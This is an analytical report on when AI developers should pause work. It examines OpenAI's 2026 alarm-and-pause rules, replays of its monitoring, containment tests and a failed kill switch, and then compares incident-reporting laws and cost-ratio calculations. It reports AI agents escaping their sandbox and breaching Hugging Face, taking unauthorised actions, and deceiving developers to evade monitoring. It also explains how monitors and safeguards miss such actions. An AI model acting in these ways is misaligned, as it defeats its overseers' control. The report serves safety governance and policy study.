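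If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the flag is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas with many alarms, work continues in unclear cases until somebody shows that the danger is real. The deadline is just as important, because without it an investigation could last for days while the agents kept working. If staff follow the rule, a suspect activity can continue for no more than half an hour after the page while its safety is in doubt.

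Suppose, for example, that 5 of every 100 such flags are genuine, and that staff can clear 80% of the false ones within the half-hour deadline without ever clearing a genuine one. They would clear 76 flags and pause 24 activities, 5 of them dangerous. A flag still uncleared at the deadline would have a 21% chance of being genuine, up from 5% when it arrived, because staff would probably have cleared a false one by then.

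If the staff had to prove that a flag was genuine before pausing, and could do so for 3 of the 5 dangerous activities, the other two would continue. At a cost ratio of 100, those two misses would cost 200 units, compared with 19 for the false pauses under OpenAI's rule.

The half-hour wait is harder to justify than the burden of proof. With 5% of flags genuine, the probability of danger is already above the 1% action threshold when the page arrives, which favours stopping first and investigating afterwards. Waiting avoids interrupting the 76 activities that staff later clear, but lets the 5 dangerous ones continue for another half-hour. If a brief interruption is a tenth as harmful as a full pause, waiting is worthwhile only if less than about 1.5% of the harm from a miss would occur in that time. If it is as harmful as a full pause, perhaps because the work has to restart from the beginning,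 the limit rises to about 15%.

OpenAI has since moved towards automatic pauses. In its September guidelines for RL training, it proposed an alert that automatically pauses an affected run before it causes harm, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, it automatically stopped work if monitoring detected that a model in training had reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

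Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which OpenAI replayed records of the Hugging Face incident through the new monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had used their full half-hour, they would have had to stop the agents more than 29 hours before the breach. But OpenAI had expanded the monitoring in response to this incident, so the replay was a fairly easy test.

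The September incident was a better test because it was new. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Stopping the model was evidently harder, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. A deadline for deciding to stop is of little use if the stop doesn't work. OpenAI later built a control that halts output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to build their own.

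Who clears an alarm also matters. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can pause a session, but the employee using the model, who has an interest in continuing, may resume it after deciding that the alarm was false. The August rule requires a conclusive answer and involves the safety and security teams as well as the researchers, which makes it harder for someone in a hurry to dismiss a warning.

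### What monitoring and pausing cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. With a fixed computing budget, a developer could run about 83% as much work with monitoring as without it, which is like losing two months a year. By comparison, the two-week RL pause and the September stop together took 25 days.

The comparison is rough because the overhead varies widely between workloads and applies only to monitored work, and the two pauses covered different kinds of training. But it suggests that continuous monitoring can reduce output more over a year than a couple of short pauses. The case for leaving safeguards on permanently therefore depends on their overhead as well as the harm they prevent.

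OpenAI gives no total cost for the pauses, but says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". When it called for common industry standards on 30 November, it also cited the competitive disadvantage of the September stop, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

These costs are the closest we have to a measured cost of a false alarm in AI, though the incidents behind the pauses were real. A false alarm that led to the same response would cost about as much, minus whatever the company gained from repairs. OpenAI gained from repairs in September, when its staff found and fixed faults that would have needed fixing anyway. The company can also reduce the harm from a long pause by choosing what to restart first. In August it gave priority to safety and alignment research, so the work most likely to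 shorten the pause didn't wait behind commercial projects.

### Replaying earlier failures

Before restoring the long-running model, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which it had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the model's unwanted actions and that those they missed were all low severity.

This is weak evidence for a restart. OpenAI didn't say how many situations it replayed. If there were 20 and none led to a serious miss, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 replays with no serious misses. OpenAI also judged severity itself, and one of the missed actions had no effect because a command timed out.

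A deeper problem with the test is that OpenAI had used the same failures to design the safeguards. The safeguards may do worse on new incidents, as warning thresholds fitted to past banking crises may do on later ones. A replay can also show no failure because the model happened not to attempt the unwanted action the second time. OpenAI acknowledges this randomness in a footnote.

Two findings support the method. OpenAI found that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. In a later study, described by OpenAI, models that scored better in tests also tended to do better in production. But some models complied with warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, possibly because of what they inferred the tests were checking. Replays may therefore be better for comparing two versions of a model than for estimating how often either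 will misbehave.

OpenAI adds that it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the weeks after access resumed. This is reasonable evidence that the model is safe to use with the safeguards on, provided the monitors would have noticed a problem, but it gives little support for loosening the safeguards. OpenAI says it has since tuned the system to interrupt less often without weakening it, a claim that needs a separate test.

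### Approving each workload and each stage

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI decided separately for each research workload whether it could resume. Workloads that ran untrusted code needed stronger isolation, and those involving Astra or cyber-attacks had to meet the strictest requirements. A significant number of workloads were still paused on 18 August.

This approach lets low-risk work restart early and gives each team specific requirements to meet. It is less reliable if separate workloads can affect one another. OpenAI designed its controls so that one compromised workload wouldn't give access to other internal networks, but its tests before the October restart still found weaknesses in the boundaries between workloads.

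Those tests were much more demanding than the July replay. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI repaired them, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Such attacks provide better evidence than a replay because they can reveal new weaknesses. But finding several flaws in a short time suggests that others remain, so the most convincing result would be another round of attacks on the repaired system that found nothing serious.

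On 28 September, three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more general condition, that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework for putting them into practice.

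One of its guidelines is close to a usable exit condition. According to The Indian Express, the guideline recommends that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further progress. A developer could publish such a threshold before training and then be held to it. The guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

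The policy of 18 November extends the idea to later stages. A model needs a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another to move to outside users. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model's good behaviour. Requiring a review is a safer default than pausing after an incident, because an unapproved model stays at its current stage even if nothing has gone wrong.

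### The dispute over the exit standard

After the July disclosures, one critic argued that OpenAI had resumed work under a circular standard that it had never published. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of development. An outsider can't tell from either requirement what result would be good enough. The critic noted that OpenAI could follow the procedure perfectly without anyone else learning whether the restart was justified.

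The critic found the same gap in other developers' frameworks and related research. The numbers these documents set in advance were for how capable a model must be before a developer has to act. Apart from security levels for protecting a model's weights, they included almost no conditions for resuming work.

Critics also complained that OpenAI had just declared its new safeguards adequate when it disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The incident happened during an evaluation in which OpenAI had turned off deployment safeguards to measure the model's cyber ability. That is a sensible way to run such a test, but it means the July replay gave no assurance about evaluations.

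A company can set the test a repaired system must pass before it has found the faults, even though it can't yet list the necessary repairs. For example, OpenAI could require no serious miss in 300 replays that weren't used to design the safeguards, and name the outside group that would check the results.

Since August, OpenAI has published its types of security requirement, its guidelines for safety cases, the findings of its attacks on its own defences and its stages of review. This answers part of the criticism, because outsiders now know much more about what the company examines, but they still don't know what results it requires. In its October account, quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI claims only that it found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. That claim doesn't specify how difficult or how visible an escape must be before the company considers the risk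 acceptable.

The promised revision of the Preparedness Framework might settle this, but it seems not to have appeared by early December. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In mid-November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* described OpenAI's testing under the framework without mentioning a new edition.

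On 30 November OpenAI proposed requiring all developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed capability levels. For the first level, OpenAI would focus on whether people can reliably monitor what a model does. It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI specifies when a developer would have to prove safety, but leaves the standard of proof for others to agree.

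A simpler condition is a fixed waiting period. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers register each new version of a model with an auditor, then use it internally only for safety testing until the period ends. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency. Anyone could check compliance by counting the days, and managers would have less reason to rush the tests. But a waiting period guarantees only time for testing. Without a required test result, a developer could find a problem and still use the model once the period ended.

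### Which restarts used a stricter line

A restart has hysteresis if the company needs better evidence to resume work than it needed to continue before the stop. The October restart was the strictest by that standard. OpenAI had cut training off from the internet, tested its containment by attacking it, and repaired the flaws it found, so it had direct evidence about its defences as well as 11 days without another incident.

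The August restarts also had to meet a stricter standard, at least for security, because OpenAI applied requirements to each workload that it had not imposed before July. The standard was still too low, since another incident followed on 20 September, 23 days after the largest run began. The evidence required for that run is harder to judge, because OpenAI wanted to see more signs of aligned behaviour in smaller runs first but never said how many would be enough.

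The evidence for a stricter restart standard is weaker for the long-running model. OpenAI stopped the model because of unauthorised actions. It added safeguards and an extra test before restoring access, but accepted that some unauthorised actions would still get through. Whether the new standard was stricter therefore depends on OpenAI's own view of which actions were serious. GPT-6.1 Astra cannot be compared because OpenAI was still withholding it.

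Even for October, outsiders had to take much of the evidence on trust. OpenAI published its account 22 days after training resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

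In November, OpenAI signed agreements for further outside assessments with METR and three other assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions and whether monitors would notice if models tried to do so. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessments are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases, so they could give outsiders an independent view of the next restart if the assessors finish before the company decides on it.

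## Incident triggers in AI law: single events and clusters of smaller ones

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves which incidents justified stopping work. Lawmakers have started to define incidents that developers must report. California and the European Union have rules on this, and a bill in the US Congress would go further. Under all three, a single incident is enough to trigger the duty to report, but that duty is the only automatic consequence for the developer. Any restriction requires a separate decision by officials.

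### Which events count

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, they must report any of four "critical safety incidents":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
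- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

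The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has nearly the same four triggers, but stolen weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt. Without a death or injury, the Hugging Face incident could be reportable in California only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. Under the federal bill, it would probably count as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define that term.

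The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which fall into four categories. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, find that all four categories require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply.

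| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must harm have occurred? | Yes, except for deception | Yes, with one partial exception | Only for the catastrophic-risk trigger |
| Is one event enough? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the rule add up small events? | No | No | No |
| Deadline for the first report | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
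| Possible inquiry | State office reviews the report | Developer finds the root cause and reassesses risk | Official reviews the report and may order an outside assessment |
| Possible restriction | None under this law | Recall by the European Commission | Suspension by the Secretary of Commerce |

### What follows a report

In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. The office can pass them to other parts of government and must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027, but the law gives it no power to stop a model. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

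The European code requires more of the developer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a developer that signs the code must report the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective action. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires developers to consider serious incidents in their continuing risk assessments, which may lead to a full reassessment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can demand information or access to a model, or order a recall, from 2 August 2026. An incident doesn't automatically trigger any of these measures.

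The FRONTIER Act comes closest to linking incidents with restrictions. After an incident, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could order an outside assessment of any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on new findings.

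Each order would have to state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. OpenAI's restarts had no published exit condition of this kind. But an order would also lapse if officials failed to renew it in time, even if the danger remained.

The bill's weak point is that it never requires the Secretary to act on a report, by issuing an order or otherwise. The largest developers would have to retain licensed outside assessors, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would still decide what to do. US bank supervisors had similar discretion in the 1980s and often waited too long.

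Representative Jay Obernolte and five colleagues introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on AI developers, so its broader triggers could replace California's.

### Ten incidents, eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether rules like these catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They designed their own framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on AI laws and on rules in public health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety. From 27 candidate factors they chose eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

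1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the incident in scope, or do existing laws exclude it, as they may for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone copy out its weights, or did its developer lose control? If so, escalate without waiting for harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, assess them together.
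5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An incident escalates if it meets the third criterion, or if it is severe and crosses borders. Less serious incidents that still matter to other countries lead to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help. The assessor discards the rest. This is a hybrid rule, with the third criterion as its short list.

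The researchers then worked through ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available. They also varied the details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code to speed up spying on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
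| Chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A pro-Russian network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, revealed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
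| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
| An army reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The framework worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had an obvious role. Its results for the Grok images and for psychological harm are less certain. Gomez and colleagues report that both reached level 3 in several categories of harm, but neither reached level 4 in any. The written rule cannot combine categories, so applying it strictly would probably have produced two alerts. The researchers instead escalated both because they judged the combined harm to be severe.

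The framework discarded the ricin case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Requiring confirmation puts the burden of proof on those who want to escalate. Under a rule-out standard, the case would have stayed open until investigators had excluded AI as a cause. The rule-out standard seems safer for a suspected weapon, at least when the first response is only an inquiry.

The exercise is useful for finding gaps, but it can't show how accurate the framework is. Gomez and colleagues tested their own rules on cases they had chosen, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some steps differently. A rule that escalated everything would also have caught the five incidents they escalated. They didn't run the framework on a large sample of ordinary incidents, so its false-alarm rate hasn't been measured.

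### Four reasons serious incidents go unreported

Gomez and colleagues trace under-detection to four features of current rules, and the most dangerous is probably the requirement for confirmed harm. A developer may quickly discover that someone has copied its model's weights but never learn what the thief did with them. In California the theft becomes reportable only after it results in death or injury. An analysis by the California State Assembly confirms that this reporting duty is narrower than the wording Gomez and colleagues quote, which also counts property damage but comes from the law's whistleblower chapter.

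The researchers would escalate before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. The theft of a model's weights can meet all three conditions.

Rules that assess each incident alone also miss harm that accumulates across incidents. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 on the five-level scale, while millions of them together could rate 4 or 5. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act provides a method for adding up such incidents.

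Other triggers are hard to apply. To decide whether an incident infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a developer would first have to list those obligations and work out how a breach of each would appear in its data. California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is much clearer, but so high that a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users could fall below it.

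Fourth, the rules are written for events with a beginning and an end. Psychological harm from chatbots may continue for years across a large population without any single incident for a developer to report.

Better triggers alone would not fix all of this, because a trigger also needs a definition and data. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that intelligence agencies and journalists found some influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems.

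### Always-notify lists and added-up incidents

Gomez and colleagues borrow their immediate triggers from the World Health Organization. Under its International Health Regulations, a country must always report smallpox, SARS or a new type of influenza that has infected people, however few cases there are. These diseases belong on a short list because they almost never appear in ordinary circumstances. Waiting for more cases would improve the evidence a little but give the disease time to spread.

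On the AI list, stolen weights fit the same test well, since theft is seldom harmless and recovering one copy doesn't undo it. Loss of control fits less well unless the term is defined narrowly. Agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their authorised scope in 2026, so a trigger that covered every such case might fire often, like the hospital rule that called a doctor for one moderately abnormal reading. A broad definition is justified if the trigger only requires a report, but an automatic suspension would need a narrower definition, such as one limited to agents that their developers have tried and failed to stop.

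For incidents that matter only in combination, the model is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms. Its detailed rules, as Gomez and colleagues summarise them, set these lines for a serious incident:

- it affects more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients;
- it lasts more than 24 hours;
- it affects at least two EU countries;
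- it costs more than €100,000.

Firms must also combine incidents that have the same root cause. Suppose a faulty update causes five outages at a bank, each affecting 25,000 different clients and costing €30,000. Each outage is below the thresholds for clients and cost, but together they affect 125,000 clients and cost €150,000, which is above both.

Counting incidents works as a trigger only if the count has a time limit. If minor incidents of one kind occur twice a month on average, a running total will reach ten in about five months even if nothing has changed. Suppose instead that a regulator escalates when at least ten occur within three months, compared with the six it would expect. If the incidents are independent, chance alone will produce ten or more in about 8% of three-month periods. If the true rate doubles, the trigger will fire in about 76% of those periods.

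The regulator must also decide what counts as the same cause. Gomez and colleagues suggest three kinds of cause (technical, capability and contextual), each with a different time limit. The definition needs to be narrow enough to keep unrelated mishaps separate, but broad enough that a developer can't treat each variation of a fault as new. Some patterns also span several companies. If the same trick defeats the safeguards of five developers, each may see only one or two cases, so somebody has to collect reports from all of them.

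Another DORA feature worth copying is the option to reclassify a major incident as non-major, which is included in the reporting form in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Data glossary and instructions for the reporting of major incidents* (2025). A firm can therefore report early and withdraw the report if the incident turns out not to be major. The number of withdrawals would also give regulators a rough measure of how many reports are false alarms, which no AI incident rule has yet produced. SB 53 lets developers amend a report but has no separate category for false alarms.

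### Harms that never start or stop

OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger set at 100,000 people would fire every week, and officials would soon ignore it, while one set at 1% of users would not fire even if the problem became ten times as common.

Gomez and colleagues propose that the trigger respond to an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. Financial firms already do this with fraud. They expect some losses every month and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance.

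A developer with more data can detect smaller changes. Suppose it checks a random sample of a million users each week and normally finds 700 with these risk factors. Chance variation has a standard deviation of about 26, so a trigger set at 780, which is 11% above normal, would produce a false alarm only about once in 14 years. With a sample of 10,000 users, the expected number is 7, and the rate would have to more than double to give equally strong evidence. Real rates also vary with the seasons and with improvements in detection, so a practical threshold would have to be higher.

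A trigger based only on the change from one reading to the next can miss a slow deterioration. If the rate rises by 1% a week, it will be about two-thirds higher after a year, but no single week's increase will look unusual. Comparing each reading with a fixed baseline avoids this problem. The regulator also has to choose whether to measure the share of users affected or their number, because if ChatGPT's user base doubled and the share stayed the same, another 500,000 people would be affected.

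The baseline is the harder problem, since it can make an existing harm seem acceptable merely because it is normal. A rate-of-change trigger therefore also needs a ceiling. The Bank of England's rules on disruption include a similar limit, requiring firms to state the point at which an interruption to an important service becomes intolerable.

Developers don't yet publish the data that such a trigger would need. OpenAI measured risk factors for mental illness, while Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that its model might weaken users' control over their own lives. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 showed severe potential for this, and the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The two measures overlap but can't be added together, and both come from occasional studies. Gomez and colleagues propose agreeing on common categories first, then monitoring them continuously, and only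 then setting tolerances. Otherwise each developer will in effect choose its own baseline.

### The case against broad triggers

Broad triggers catch more of the dangerous incidents, but they also create more reports for officials to review. Suppose ten developers each report 50 losses of control a year and an official spends three days on each report. The reviews would take 1,500 working days a year, or about seven full-time staff. If the definition also covered every minor breach of a test environment, and each developer had 5,000 of those a year, the work would take nearly 700 staff.

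The chairs who led the drafting of the European code already consider the EU's AI Office too small. In a statement published with the safety chapter, they recommend increasing its safety unit to 100 people. They drafted the chapter for between 5 and 15 developers, but warn that the AI Act's training-compute threshold may soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the most advanced. An overloaded agency can miss an important incident report.

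Reporting also takes time from engineers who are trying to contain an incident. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred, so many early reports will be incomplete. A short first notice, with details to follow, would keep most of the benefit and take less of the engineers' time. To limit the burden on smaller companies, California penalizes only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the European code lets small firms comply in simpler ways.

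A more serious objection is that a duty to report incidents gives developers a reason to look for them less carefully. Developers see most of the early signs of danger and, as Gomez and colleagues observe, have the least incentive to report them. Near misses are especially easy to leave out of the record because nobody outside the company knows they happened. Suppose a broad trigger covers 90% of dangerous incidents, but developers, fearing the consequences, record only 60% of those, so the trigger catches 54%. A narrower trigger that covers only 60% of dangerous incidents would catch slightly more, 57%, if developers recorded 95% of those.

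Aviation reduces this problem by investigating near misses without assigning blame. AI rules have adopted parts of that approach. Under the European code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. But no binding AI framework requires developers to report near misses in general, according to Gomez and colleagues.

The code also calls for developers to keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, because evidence may be lost or overwritten by the time they notice an incident. Keeping these records makes it harder for developers to avoid a duty by not looking for incidents, especially if outside auditors can inspect the records. A regulator could then require full reports only for the most serious events and collect near misses as brief, confidential entries that it counts by cause. Near misses would still count towards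 a trigger, but a developer would have less to lose by recording each one.

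## A combined trigger for frontier AI, worked through with disputed costs

The incident rules in California and the European Union don't combine incidents with test results, and they don't state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A trigger that did both could use five indicators: dangerous-capability tests, unauthorised behaviour by models, safeguard failures, clusters of incidents, and the speed-up of AI research by AI. The trigger here is an illustration, and any number in it without a named source is an assumption. Its results depend heavily on how bad a miss is, which is also what people disagree about most.

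### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The usual argument for a high cost ratio is that a company can resume work after a false alarm but can't undo a catastrophe. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalized a version of this argument in a 1974 paper about whether to develop a natural area. They showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information may arrive, waiting has a value of its own, even for someone who is neutral about risk.

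Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which it can never recall. Publishing a harmless model gains 1 unit, publishing a dangerous one loses 39, and the probability of danger is 2%. Publishing now has a positive average value of 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 39, or 0.2. Now suppose the developer could wait three months, lose 0.25 units by doing so, and learn for certain whether the model is dangerous. It would then publish only a harmless model, so waiting would be worth 0.98 − 0.25, or 0.73 on average.

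Waiting has option value only if the developer runs new tests in the meantime, and those tests would have to catch about a third of dangerous models to justify the delay. If they caught none, the wait would lower the average result to −0.05. A trigger should therefore specify what the developer must find out during the pause.

*Radical Optionality* applies similar reasoning to governments, arguing that they should keep their options open because nobody knows what abilities, benefits and risks the most powerful AI systems will bring.

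Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is biased, which is a problem for a policy of waiting for strong evidence before acting. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than others. A good record can precede a disaster, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful missions.

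These biases are a good reason to treat the absence of warnings as weak evidence of safety. They don't show how bad a miss would be, so they support raising the estimated probability of danger more than raising the cost ratio.

### Rivals, lost benefits and doubtful estimates

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether anyone can do this calculation. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. There is no useful record or precise model of AI catastrophes, so estimates of their probability are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. No one can reliably measure the benefits lost when a policy restricts access to AI, either.

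*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus in reply to an earlier essay by the pair, argues that stated probabilities let people track who forecasts well. Such tracking works better for frequent events than for a catastrophe that may happen once. But a developer still has to decide whether to continue, and either choice implies some view of the odds.

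Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of doing so. In their experience, this concern motivated many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024. A trigger that often fires without an explanation the public accepts could therefore lose the support it needs to work.

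Their May 2026 Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds that adversaries can match the most advanced models within months, so restrictions would delay them only briefly. The restrictions would have to become harsher to keep working, perhaps until each new model needed a licence. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, such as better software security and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

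A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. The two accept that well-run evaluations before release could give defenders more time to prepare. Their objection therefore applies much more strongly to a long ban than to a short check.

### Growth and longer lives against the risk of catastrophe

The economist Charles Jones has modelled the trade-off between faster economic growth and a risk of human extinction from AI. In his analysis, the risk worth taking depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

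A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, and AI would multiply consumption tenfold. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable (logarithmic utility), the gain is ln 10, or 2.3, on top of the 6. People would then accept an extinction risk of up to 2.3/8.3, or 28%. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, so that utility is a constant minus 1/consumption, the gain is only 0.9 and the acceptable risk is 13%. A hundredfold increase in consumption would raise the acceptable risk to 43% in the first case but only 14% in the second.

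Longer lives change the result because extra years needn't lose value in the same way. Someone who expects to live 40 more years without AI, and could live 60 with it, would accept up to a one-in-three risk of immediate death if they cared only about expected years of life.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting from the standpoint of people alive today. In an online version of the paper, he notes that he left out the impersonal goal of minimising existential risk, and that other factors matter too. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

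These large risks come from comparing having AI with never having it, whereas a trigger usually decides whether to have it now or somewhat later. Suppose, in the spirit of Bostrom's argument, that all that matters is whether people alive today survive to benefit from superintelligence. About 0.8% of the world's people die each year, so if the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it reduces that risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A two-week delay has to reduce it by only about 0.03 points.

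Bostrom argues that, under many assumptions, the best strategy is to reach advanced capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

It also matters who sets the cost ratio. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a risk of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. This is a reason not to let developers choose the ratio alone.

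### A two-week check and an open-ended stop need different lines

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the trigger does. For the illustration, danger means that a model could cause severe, irreversible harm that its present safeguards wouldn't prevent. The trigger has three possible responses, and stronger ones prevent more of the expected harm:

| Response | Length | Share of the harm it prevents |
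|---|---|---|
| Outside check | two weeks | 50% |
| Pause | three months | 80% |
| Open-ended stop | two years on average | 95% |

To compare costs, the harm from a miss can be expressed in years of halted work at the developer. A stronger response is worthwhile when

probability of danger × extra harm prevented > extra cost.

If a miss is as bad as 40 years of halted work, moving from a check to a pause prevents another 30% of that harm, equivalent to 12 years of halted work. It also halts work for another 11 weeks, or 0.21 years. The pause is therefore worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds 0.21/12, or 1.8%.

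| Response | Line if a miss equals 4 years of halted work | 40 years | 400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week check | 1.9% | 0.19% | 0.019% |
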